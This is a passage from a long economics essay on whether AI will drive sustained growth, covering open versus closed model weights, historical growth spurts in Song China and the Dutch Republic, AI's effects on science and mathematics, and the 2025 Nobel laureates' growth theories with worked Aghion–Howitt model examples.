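Delaying publication sets readers back further in a fast-moving field. In Cornwall, holding back results for six months would have left readers about 1.3% behind. If the efficiency of AI software triples each year, the same delay leaves readers of AI papers behind by a factor of about 1.7. Secrecy also makes laboratories repeat one another's failed experiments, which uses up scarce computing power.

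But the profits from secrecy can fund research that would not otherwise happen. If a model costs $1 billion to train and its developer releases the weights, a competitor can sell the same service for little more than the cost of running it. The developer may then never recover the $1 billion. Protection therefore matters most when the first version is expensive. Sharing matters most for the many cheap improvements that follow, so open weights should speed up the adaptation of existing models more than the training of new leading ones.

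Openness also gives more people the means to do harm. A company that sells access to a model can watch for misuse and close accounts. Once it has released the weights, it cannot recall them, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A serious attack could lead governments to restrict AI, so openness could slow adoption as well as speed it up.

Access to a finished product does not provide the knowledge needed to build or improve it, and confusing the two is the main error in arguments about open AI. The operators of a Cornish mine could run a Watt engine for twenty years without learning to design a better one. Likewise, a billion people could use a chatbot while only a few thousand knew how to train its successor. Developers can transfer some of a model's ability to a smaller model by training the smaller one on its answers, as DeepSeek did with about 800,000 examples, most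 of them generated by R1. But users of the smaller models did not learn how to produce a better R1.

A growth forecast should therefore count these groups separately. The number of users and how intensively they use AI affect how soon it raises output in ordinary work. The number of teams that can reproduce and improve a leading model affects how fast the technology itself advances. Forecasters who claim that open AI will speed up research should show that outsiders have made improvements that other developers then adopted.

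## Checking whether an AI surge could stall

Even if AI developers shared everything they learned, AI might bring only a temporary burst of growth. Many economies before 1800 grew quickly for decades and then stopped. In the *Journal of World History* (2002), the American sociologist Jack Goldstone calls such an episode an efflorescence. He describes population, living standards, cities and technology advancing together without an industrial society following. His examples include medieval Europe, the Dutch Golden Age and China under the Qing dynasty.

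*Why and where did modern economic growth begin?* (Goldstone, 2015) defines modern growth as a sustained acceleration in income per person that comes from innovation across energy, materials, transport, government, industry and the organization of work. Making much more iron or cotton alone is not enough. By that standard, an AI boom confined to software and data centres would not be a second Industrial Revolution, however fast those sectors grew.

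In *Seven centuries of European economic growth and decline*, Fouquet and Broadberry (2015) measured how often growth started and failed in six European economies. They count a growth phase when income per person rises by at least 1.5% a year for four years running, and a downturn when it falls by at least 1.5% a year for three.

| Century | Share of years in growth phases | Share of years in downturns |
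|---|---|---|
| 1500s | 2.3% | 8.7% |
| 1600s | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| 1700s | 1.3% | 5.8% |
| 1800s | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| 1900s | 40.0% | 3.2% |

Downturns were only somewhat rarer in the twentieth century than in the seventeenth, but growth phases were about thirty times as common. Modern economies usually start growing again after a shock, whereas earlier ones often did not. Italy took more than 400 years to regain the income per person it had reached by the mid-fifteenth century.

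### Song China and the Dutch Republic

The Song dynasty ruled China from 960 to 1279, though only the south after 1127. A fast-ripening rice that allowed two harvests a year helped the population roughly double to more than 100 million by about 1100. The government issued paper money, and northern ironmasters smelted iron with coal or coke some six centuries before Abraham Darby did. The historian Robert Hartwell estimated from tax records that iron output reached about 125,000 tons in 1078, though other historians think the records are too patchy to support that figure. Income per person seems to have fluctuated at a high level without a sustained rise, so growth under the Song mostly meant supporting many more people at a good standard of living.

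Fouquet and Broadberry find that income per person in Holland, the richest province of the Dutch Republic, rose by 70% between 1505 and 1595. (They give this as 1.3% a year, but it works out at about 0.6%.) Van Zanden and van Leeuwen (2011), in *The character of growth before ‘modern economic growth’*, combined tax, shipping and price records for 27 branches of the economy. They conclude that technology advanced quickly from about 1540 to 1620, when the Dutch developed cheaper cargo ships and wind-powered sawmills. Total factor productivity then fell in the mid-seventeenth century and rose again after the 1660s, but only through small improvements.

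Holland levelled off at a high income and did not collapse. In *Persistent but not consistent* (2012), van Zanden and van Leeuwen put average growth in income per person at 0.19% a year between 1347 and 1807, enough to multiply it by about 2.4. An AI efflorescence could also leave people much better off. If income per person grew by 10% a year for a decade and then stopped growing, it would end up at the level that steady 2% growth from the same starting point would take 48 years to reach.

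### Why the growth stopped

Mokyr's explanation is that people can improve a technique only so far without knowing why it works. For example, in 1313 the Chinese official Wang Zhen described a water-powered machine that twisted thread on 32 spindles at once. It worked on ramie, a plant with long fibres, but nobody adapted it to cotton's shorter ones, and it fell out of use.

War is the most obvious alternative explanation. In 1127 Jurchen invaders captured the Song capital, Kaifeng, and carried off a great astronomical clock that the official Su Song had built there. Later attempts to rebuild it from his written account failed, so war could destroy tacit skill as well as property. But southern China prospered for another century and a half, until the Mongols conquered it. The Dutch evidence is also mixed. Technology improved fastest during the Dutch revolt against Spain, so war did not prevent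 invention, but the surge faded around 1621, when a twelve-year truce with Spain ended.

Political change fits the dates less well. China's Ming dynasty restricted private sea trade from 1371, almost a century after the Song fell. England shut Dutch ships out of much of its trade in 1651, about thirty years after Dutch productivity growth faded.

The historian Mark Elvin blames resource limits for China's failure to mechanize. Population growth made land and materials scarce and labour cheap, so labour-saving machines were hardly worth building. His argument is close to Robert Allen's about wages and the spinning jenny, and it explains the fate of the 32-spindle machine about as well as Mokyr's account does. But Elvin's argument does not fit Holland, where wages were high and peat and wind supplied plenty of energy.

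Vested interests may have slowed both economies. China's civil service examinations drew talented people towards literature and government, but the examinations expanded during the Song boom, so they cannot easily explain its end. In 1623, after weavers protested, the Dutch authorities began restricting looms that wove several ribbons at once. The timing fits the Dutch slowdown, but ribbon-making was a small industry.

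Mokyr's account also has difficulty with the Dutch, whose scientists, including Christiaan Huygens, were among the best in Europe. The account could still hold if these scientists knew little that was useful to shipbuilders and millwrights, as Cohen's survey of seventeenth-century crafts suggests. But English scientists had no more to offer craftsmen at the time, and income per person in England still rose by more than 50% in the second half of the century. Holland also lost its lead partly because competitors had learned to copy its methods.

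War and trade shocks therefore explain the timing of the stalls better than a lack of understanding does. Mokyr's account better explains why growth after 1800 survived similar shocks, although understanding was only one of the changes. Goldstone attributes the difference to a combination of fossil-fuelled engines, experimental science and craftsmen educated in mechanics.

### Exhausted opportunities or taller ladders

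Growth could also end because the best inventions have already been made. The economist Robert Gordon argues that electric light, running water and the car changed daily life in ways that can happen only once. Travel became much faster between the horse and the jet airliner, for example, but has hardly sped up since the 1950s. Gordon estimates that American total factor productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970 but only 0.4% a year from 2004 to 2014. He expects public debt and an ageing population to slow growth further.

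In the Nobel lecture, Mokyr answers that science builds "taller and taller ladders" to fruit that was once out of reach, and that the best fruit may be near the top. These ladders often start with scientific instruments. Early microscopes blurred images and surrounded them with false colours. In 1830 Joseph Jackson Lister designed a lens that largely corrected both faults, which let biologists see bacteria clearly and helped them develop germ theory. The published text of the lecture, as quoted by Conversable Economist, gives lasers as a more recent example. Physicists used them to detect gravitational waves, and other scientists use them to analyse proteins and Martian rocks.

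The two agree on more than the metaphor suggests. Mokyr accepts that without new science, the picking "will become leaner and leaner". He also thinks growth from investment, trade and better institutions runs into diminishing returns. If shipping a barrel of herring costs 20 coins, halving the cost saves 10, halving it again saves 5, and the total saving can never exceed 20. Diminishing returns of this kind could help explain why a trading economy like Holland's slowed down.

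In the idea production function, Gordon's view corresponds to a high β, and Mokyr's to repeated rises in δ, the productivity of research. If β is 3.1, a fixed number of researchers could keep ideas growing by 1.3% a year only if new tools doubled δ about every 17 years.

Mokyr's case would be stronger if research productivity jumped in field after field when better instruments arrived, and if the jumps were large enough to offset the rising difficulty of research. If productivity kept falling at the old rate despite them, or if new inventions did little for living standards, that would favour Gordon. Drug research has so far given some support to each side. Mokyr's lecture includes a chart of "Eroom's law", the halving of the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research roughly every nine years from 1950, despite great advances in biology. But the partial recovery that Bloom and colleagues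 recorded between 2007 and 2014 is what one would expect if some of those advances took decades to lead to new drugs.

### AI and the range of scientific topics

AI would be a ladder in Mokyr's sense if it opened up new areas of research. It could also help scientists use up familiar ones faster. Some evidence that it has comes from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues, which is also the source of cpwalker's figures on scientists' output and range of topics. They examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to identify which papers used AI, based on titles and abstracts, and checked its classifications against those of human experts. It identified 310,957 such papers, 0.75% of the total.

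Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became research project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space in which papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew samples of papers and measured the distance from each sample's centre to its farthest paper. This distance was typically 4.63% shorter for AI papers. Papers that cited the same earlier work also cited one another 22% less often when that work had used AI. Hao and colleagues take this as a sign that many researchers were working on the same popular topics without engaging with each other.

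The 4.63% is the difference in topic coverage between AI papers and other papers, not a decline in the range of topics covered by science as a whole. AI papers were too small a share of the total to have much direct effect on that overall range. Most of the AI in the study also predates large language models. Hao and colleagues still found higher output among AI users when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they accept that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

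Data availability seemed to explain the narrowing best, because AI papers clustered where data were plentiful. If so, AI that supplies missing data should have the opposite effect. Hill and Stein (2026) studied such a case in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*. In July 2021, researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of protein structures predicted by AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system. Basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown then rose by 15–40% relative to research on proteins with known structures.

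The predictions became available almost overnight, so this is better evidence of AI's effects than a comparison of users with non-users. But it concerns one tool in one field. Hill and Stein also found no sign that early drug development had shifted toward the proteins AlphaFold2 made easier to study, and nobody has yet shown that the tool led to better drugs.

### Solving problems without understanding them

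Mokyr's question applies most directly to mathematics, because AI can now produce a correct proof before any person understands why it works. In September 2026, AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize (Gans, 2026, *The Mathematicians are struggling*). About a week later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration, which *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) gives in full.

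The medallists accept that AI can solve major open problems in many fields, but they object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem reliably brought new ideas, which mathematicians then simplified and taught until they reached textbooks. If AI companies announce proofs faster than people can absorb them, this process could break down even as the number of known truths rises, leaving mathematics with more of what Mokyr would call recipes but without the understanding that used to accompany them.

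Mathematicians disagree about how serious this is. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees that the field faces a crisis but not that understanding must always be the main aim. He and some other mathematicians see understanding mainly as a means of solving problems. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they do not fully understand. In the other response, M. Levent Doğan argues that universities rewarded the production of papers long before AI became so good at producing them. As a remedy, Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving novel explanations the kind of academic credit that new proofs have had.

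The important question for growth forecasts is whether the understanding has to be human. Mokyr's argument requires only that whoever chooses the next experiment can tell which variations are worth trying. If AI systems can do that, progress could continue even when people do not understand it, though the medallists would still have lost what they value. One test is whether methods from AI proofs also solve other problems. If each proof remains an isolated result, AI mathematics would resemble the dead ends Mokyr describes.

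### Whether institutions decide if discovery compounds

Drawing on Mokyr, cpwalker's essay argues that institutions will decide whether AI-driven discovery keeps building on itself. As part of this argument, it calls for researchers to share failures and surprising results. Its central concern is a "return channel" through which engineers and doctors could report surprising results to scientists. In 2020, for example, Toyota engineers found that a battery material was cracking because pores formed at an internal boundary, which existing theory had not predicted. Researchers at Vanderbilt University revised the theory, and the new version helped engineers design better batteries. Companies usually keep such failures to themselves. AI could make the problem worse, because someone who relies on an automated tool may be unable to tell a real anomaly from a faulty prediction.

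The essay dates from about spring 2026, and later results have overtaken some of its claims about AI's limits:

| Claim in the essay | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI had stopped solving open mathematical problems without human help | AI has since solved major open problems, including a Millennium Prize problem |
| Only 6.5% of 200 solutions by a Google DeepMind system were "meaningfully correct" | This describes an early-2026 system and is a poor guide to current ones |
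| A research system was right on 85% of data analysis but only 57.9% of interpretation | The figures are from October 2025, so they are weak evidence about present systems |
| No AI had produced a result that redefined its field | Solving a famous problem does not by itself refute this |

These results matter because cpwalker says institutions would be "an afterthought" if full automation of discovery were imminent. The case that it is imminent has become stronger in mathematics, where a proof needs no new data, but has changed less in medicine or battery design, where AI still needs observations that nobody has published. The argument for a return channel is therefore strongest in the experimental sciences.

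The claim that institutions decide the outcome is harder to support. Van Zanden and van Leeuwen observe that Holland's institutions were already remarkably modern when its growth slowed, which suggests that good institutions are not enough on their own to sustain growth.

### Telling one kind of stall from another

People who predict that the AI boom will end may mean that share prices will fall, that technical progress will halt or that economic growth will end, and each of these can happen without the others.

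British railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. Yet by Crafts's estimates, railways added more to annual growth between 1850 and 1870 than in the previous twenty years, because the track and engines were still there. AI chips wear out and become obsolete much sooner than track, so a long slump in investment would do more damage to AI. Capability could also plateau, since developers would have less money for computing.

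If AI capability stopped improving, AI would still contribute to growth for a time, because firms would still be learning to use the AI they already had. Growth in the rest of the economy could also stop while AI kept improving, if the improvements did not reach the tasks that limit output.

| Kind of stall | Observable sign | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Financial slump | Spending on new data centres falls for several quarters and AI companies struggle to raise money | A sharp fall in share prices over a few weeks |
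| Plateau in AI capability | The length of task that AI can complete stops growing for a year or more, although developers keep using more computing | One disappointing model, or a benchmark on which scores are already near 100% |
| End to economy-wide growth | Output per hour stops rising in most industries for about a decade | A recession, or a return from very fast growth to 2% a year |

The last sign takes the longest to appear. If AI raised growth to 10% and growth then fell back to 2%, the surge would have ended, but the economy would still be growing faster than Holland's did in its best century.

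## What the 2025 Nobel-winning theories say about AI

The 2025 Nobel prize in economics went to three people who explained why growth since about 1800 has not stalled as earlier growth in Holland did. Some writers cite the prize to support predictions of fast economic growth from AI, and others cite it to support predictions of slow growth. To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know whether it relies on the prize-winning work, a laureate's other research, or a laureate's remarks in an interview.

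### What the committee rewarded

According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They show how new technology can drive sustained growth* (2025), Mokyr received half of the prize "for having identified the prerequisites for sustained growth through technological progress". Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half "for the theory of sustained growth through creative destruction", which they modeled mathematically in 1992. Creative destruction is growth through innovations that displace older products and the firms selling them.

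The Nobel Prize announcement does not mention AI. The prize's background paper suggests that AI could strengthen Mokyr's feedback loop but gives no growth rate or date. It ends by warning that growth could stop if a few firms dominate markets, governments restrict academic freedom, or groups that stand to lose block change. The committee therefore endorsed no forecast of an AI boom or disappointment. The award also did not cover the 2017 paper in which Aghion and colleagues asked whether AI could make growth explosive.

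### How the Aghion–Howitt model works

Growth in rich countries looks steady, even though more than 10% of American companies close each year and about as many open. Aghion and Howitt's model shows how this turnover can produce steady growth.

In the model, the firm with the best version of a product holds a patent and earns a monopoly profit. Other firms do research in the hope of replacing it. When one succeeds, productivity rises from A to γA, where γ is greater than 1, and the old leader loses its profit. Rivals then try to overtake the new leader. Aghion, in *The Economics of Creative Destruction*, his Nobel lecture, gives the average growth rate as

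g = λ × z × ln γ.

Here z is the amount of research and λ is the number of innovations that a unit of research produces in an average year, so λz innovations arrive in an average year. Each innovation multiplies productivity by γ, which raises the logarithm of productivity by ln γ. The logarithm therefore rises by λz ln γ in an average year, which is the growth rate.

The idea production function also has a λ, but that one measures how much extra researchers duplicate one another's work, so putting an estimate of one λ into the other formula would give a meaningless answer. The closest equivalent to this λ in the idea production function is δ, the productivity of research.

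Suppose 5% of workers do research, so z is 0.05. If λ is 4 and each innovation raises productivity by 10%, an innovation arrives every five years on average and growth is 0.2 × ln 1.1, or about 1.9% a year. If AI doubles λ, growth doubles to 3.8%, and productivity doubles in 18 years instead of 36.

If dominant firms also use their profits to keep rivals out, by buying them, blocking them with patents or denying them data, fewer outsiders will expect research to be profitable, so z will fall.

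| Case | λ | z | Innovations per year | Gain from each | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 10% | 1.9% |
| AI doubles λ | 8 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 10% | 3.8% |
| AI doubles λ, but blocking halves research | 8 | 0.025 | 0.20 | 10% | 1.9% |
| AI doubles λ, but blocking cuts research by 70% | 8 | 0.015 | 0.12 | 10% | 1.1% |
| AI doubles λ, but each innovation is half as large | 8 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 5% | 2.0% |

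If blocking cuts research by 70%, growth ends up lower than before AI, even though each researcher is twice as productive. The last row shows that doubling the number of innovations barely raises growth if each is half as large, so a count of new products or patents is weak evidence of faster growth.

Faster innovation could also discourage research, because each new leader expects to lose its position sooner. If profits are constant and the interest rate is r, an innovation is worth

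yearly profit ÷ (r + λz).

With r at 5%, doubling the arrival rate from 0.2 to 0.4 reduces the value of an innovation from 4 years' profit to about 2.2. But each researcher produces twice as many innovations, so research pays about 11% more. In this example, the threat of faster replacement offsets most of the extra incentive.

The Aghion–Howitt model's most important assumption for AI is that every innovation raises productivity by the same percentage, however many came before it (a β of zero). A one-off doubling of λ therefore permanently doubles the growth rate, and after fifty years productivity is 2.6 times as high as it would have been. If β were 3.1, the productivity gain would level off at about 25%. Anyone who uses the model's formula to forecast economic growth from AI is assuming that ideas do not get harder to find.

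### When competition helps innovation

Aghion identifies a central contradiction in the theory. Innovators need the prospect of monopoly profits, but once they earn those profits, they can use them to stop the next innovator. In the original model, only outsiders innovate. Later versions let the leading firm respond. Competition then pushes a leader with close rivals to innovate to stay ahead, but it may lead a firm that is far behind to give up.

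In Brown University's *Q&A with Peter Howitt* (2025), Howitt says the incentive to escape competition turned out to be the stronger effect in many markets. He concludes that the United States and other industrialized countries should probably enforce antitrust law more vigorously.

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) argue that with earlier digital technology, companies such as Google and Amazon raised productivity at first and only later grew large enough to discourage new firms. With AI, the same companies are dominant from the start, especially in data and computing power. This could make it harder for new firms to enter the AI industry, though cheap AI could make it easier to start businesses that use it in most other industries.

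### Aghion's estimate of AI's effect on growth

Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI will raise productivity growth by 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year over a decade. By the end of the decade, productivity would be about 8% to 14% higher than without AI.

Aghion and Bunel get this range by assuming that AI will add as much to growth as electricity did in Europe or as computers and communications technology did in the United States.

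| Wave | Labour productivity growth before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in Europe | 1.8% (1899–1913) | 3.1% (1921–1932) | 1.4% (1933–1938) |
| Computers and communications in the US | 1.4% (1984–1995) | 2.2% (1996–2007) | 1.0% (2008–2017) |

The 1.3-point gain comes from electricity and the 0.8-point gain from computers. Diane Coyle's article for the Bennett School of Public Policy gives a similar figure for the late 1990s, when the spread of broadband added about one point to American growth. In both waves in the table, growth later fell below its starting rate, though the Depression and the 2008 financial crisis probably contributed. Aghion and Bunel also expect the boost from AI to be temporary, ending once the whole economy has adopted the technology.

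This method assumes the size of the effect instead of deriving it from anything about AI. It also depends on the chosen start date. Aghion and Bunel say that electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity, and they count thirty years from the 1990s, when machine learning became prominent, which would put the start of the gains in the mid-2020s. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would put it in the 2050s.

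Their second method uses a formula from the economist Daron Acemoglu:

TFP gain over ten years = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × labour cost saving × labour's share of costs.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel, central case | Aghion and Bunel, highest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 68% |
| Exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 80% |
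| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 40% |
| Labour's share | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| TFP gain per year (points) | 0.07 | 0.68 | 1.24 |

Acemoglu's gain of 0.7% over ten years is easy to confuse with Aghion and Bunel's gain of 0.68 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel call 0.68 their median estimate, but it comes from one chosen set of inputs. Using the middle of the range for each input would give about 0.43.

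Secondary sources disagree about Aghion and Bunel's study. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) correctly report its estimate as about one percentage point of extra growth a year. Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026) lists 0.2–0.4 points a year, an estimate that Aghion and Bunel do not make. Aghion and Bunel also leave out any effect of AI on the production of ideas, although the Apollo chart lists AI's boost to innovation as one of their key assumptions. They say that including this effect could raise growth permanently by an amount that is hard to quantify.

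The estimate therefore does not test the prize-winning model, in which growth comes from new ideas. It also dates from June 2024, and its evidence on cost savings comes from early AI assistants for programmers, analysts and customer service staff. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider 4–5% a year a reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10–15 years and growth above 10% extremely unlikely. If growth would otherwise be 2%, their baseline implies that AI adds 2 to 3 percentage points, roughly twice what Aghion and Bunel expected.

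### Mokyr on research, investment and institutions

On a slide in his Nobel lecture of December 2025, Mokyr calls AI a fabulous research assistant. The same slide has a longer passage that praises AI as "the best research assistant ever devised", but Mokyr notes underneath that ChatGPT wrote it, so quoting it as his judgment would be a mistake. One of Mokyr's own examples is GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that has identified 2.2 million new crystal structures. Aghion and Bunel also mention GNoME but add that scientists still have to test such materials by experiment.

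Mokyr is enthusiastic about AI but refuses to predict its economic effect. He told Aventine that its most neglected benefit may be services tailored to individuals. Schools and hospitals often have to treat people alike, and AI could adapt teaching or treatment to each person. He also expects ageing populations to cause a shortage of workers, not of jobs, which helps explain why he would be content if AI kept living standards from falling. If total hours worked fall by 1% a year, output per hour has to rise by about 1% a year to keep output level.

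By November 2026 Mokyr thought that investment in AI looked like "something of a speculative bubble", though he did not find this abnormal. According to Chicago Booth Review's *What a Nobel Laureate Fears More than AI*, he still wants AI to advance faster, because ageing and climate change are urgent problems. His remark about a bubble is therefore poor support for a forecast that AI will do little for growth.

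In Aghion and Howitt's model, research can be profitable for the winner and still waste resources. This kind of overinvestment also differs from a bubble, in which investors lose money because the expected profits never arrive. Suppose a company spends $5 billion on an AI model that captures $8 billion of a rival's profits but is worth only $1 billion more to customers than the rival's model. The company gains $3 billion, but society loses $4 billion. Aghion and Howitt's model also allows for too little research, because later inventors build on an innovation without paying for it.

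Mokyr worries more about institutions than about AI. In the lecture he compares institutions to species, which can adapt to gradual change but may die out after a sudden shock. He thinks innovation needs rewards for talented people, open competition between ideas, freedom to move between countries, and a government that is neither too controlling nor too absent. He thinks the rewards are greater than ever, but that trade barriers, populism, hostility to immigrants and online misinformation threaten the other conditions. Any of these threats could slow growth even if AI kept improving.

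### Howitt and Aghion on jobs and politics

*Nobel laureate economist's talk focuses on 'creative destruction'* (Stafford, 2026) reports that Howitt told an audience at Emory University he could not predict AI's impact and advised them not to panic. Howitt is more optimistic than pessimistic. In the Brown interview he calls AI a "great acceleration" of general-purpose technology, but he also says that for a long time such technologies seem to have only negative effects on most people, and that they often pay off in ways nobody expected.

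Howitt's main concerns are inequality and political resistance. In Marketplace's *Nobel laureate Peter Howitt on the transformative power of AI* (2025), he suggests that a very good speechwriter could work ten times as fast with AI, and that a few such people could earn enormous amounts. He would regulate AI, because developers can choose between designs that replace workers and designs that make workers more productive. If most voters do not benefit, he expects them to find ways to block the technology.

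Howitt's Nobel lecture also included a paragraph written by ChatGPT about AI's potential to destroy jobs. A Brown University (2025) report on the lecture quotes Howitt as saying that generative AI could displace many jobs because it automates "complex cognitive work". ChatGPT may have written that sentence, so the interviews are more reliable evidence of his views.

Aghion is more confident about employment. According to Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, he argues that AI will make companies more productive, so that demand for their products rises and they hire more people. But a company whose workers become twice as productive needs more of them only if it sells more than twice as much. Aghion does not expect the market to take care of everyone who loses a job, and he recommends Denmark's system, which lets firms dismiss workers easily but gives the unemployed generous support and retraining.

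### Naudé's critique

In *To Infinity and Beyond!* (2026), the economist Wim Naudé credits the laureates with showing why scientific knowledge matters and how special the conditions for sustained growth are. But he dismisses much of their work as "anthropocentric stories" in which growth is the purpose of innovation, and says they barely consider whether more growth is desirable.

He objects on historical grounds that Mokyr gives too little weight to coal, the seizure of common land, and colonial conquest. In his view, coal gave people time for science and education by replacing human muscle power. The evidence on European cities supports part of this, but England used coal long before growth took off, so energy cannot be the whole explanation.

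Naudé also argues that growth cannot continue forever on a finite planet. He cites a calculation that if energy use keeps growing by 2.3% a year, its waste heat will boil the Earth's surface in about 400 years, even if all the energy is clean. Energy use would by then have grown nearly 9,000-fold, a level it would reach in about 35 years if it grew by 30% a year. The objection therefore matters little for a decade of 5% growth, but it is serious for anyone who expects explosive growth to last for decades. Such growth would have to become far less dependent on energy, which Naudé doubts will happen because the world's use of raw materials has closely tracked GDP.

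Naudé's most useful point about AI is that it could weaken demand. AI systems do not buy consumer goods, so if they replace workers and a few owners receive all the profits, firms may struggle to find customers. Owners could spend the profits on more data centres, but only as long as they expected people to eventually buy what the data centres produced.

Some of his other arguments about AI are weaker. He dismisses the prospect of AI that could replace all human labour by citing economists' judgments from 2021 and 2022, which predate the current systems. He also misreads the 2017 model by Aghion and colleagues as one in which AI easily substitutes for human researchers. The model sets a parameter, ρ, below zero, so the elasticity of substitution, 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), is below 1 (0.5 if ρ is −1). This means AI and people are poor substitutes, and the slowest tasks hold research back.

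Naudé concludes from that model that AI can raise long-run growth through research only if new ideas do not become harder to find. This is not true in general, because enough automation can satisfy Davidson and colleagues' condition for explosive growth even when every kind of research has diminishing returns.

### Why the theories do not give a takeoff date

The Aghion–Howitt formula shows how much would have to change for a growth forecast to come true. If each innovation raises productivity by 10%, growth of 30% a year requires about 2.75 innovations a year, nearly fourteen times as many as in the earlier example. The model can't predict when AI will make that rate possible, because λ is an input. Growth stays steady as long as λ, z and γ do, so a forecast of accelerating growth needs a separate explanation of why one of them would keep rising.

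Mokyr's feedback loop could produce acceleration, but he does not estimate how large each round of advances will be or how long it will take. His work and the Aghion–Howitt model identify conditions for innovation to continue: an understanding of why techniques work, people who can apply it, rewards for innovators, room for new firms, and a society that accepts change. A country could meet all these conditions and grow at 2% a year for another century. To predict an AI takeoff date, a forecaster also needs evidence about how quickly AI is improving, which tasks it can take over, and how soon firms will use it.
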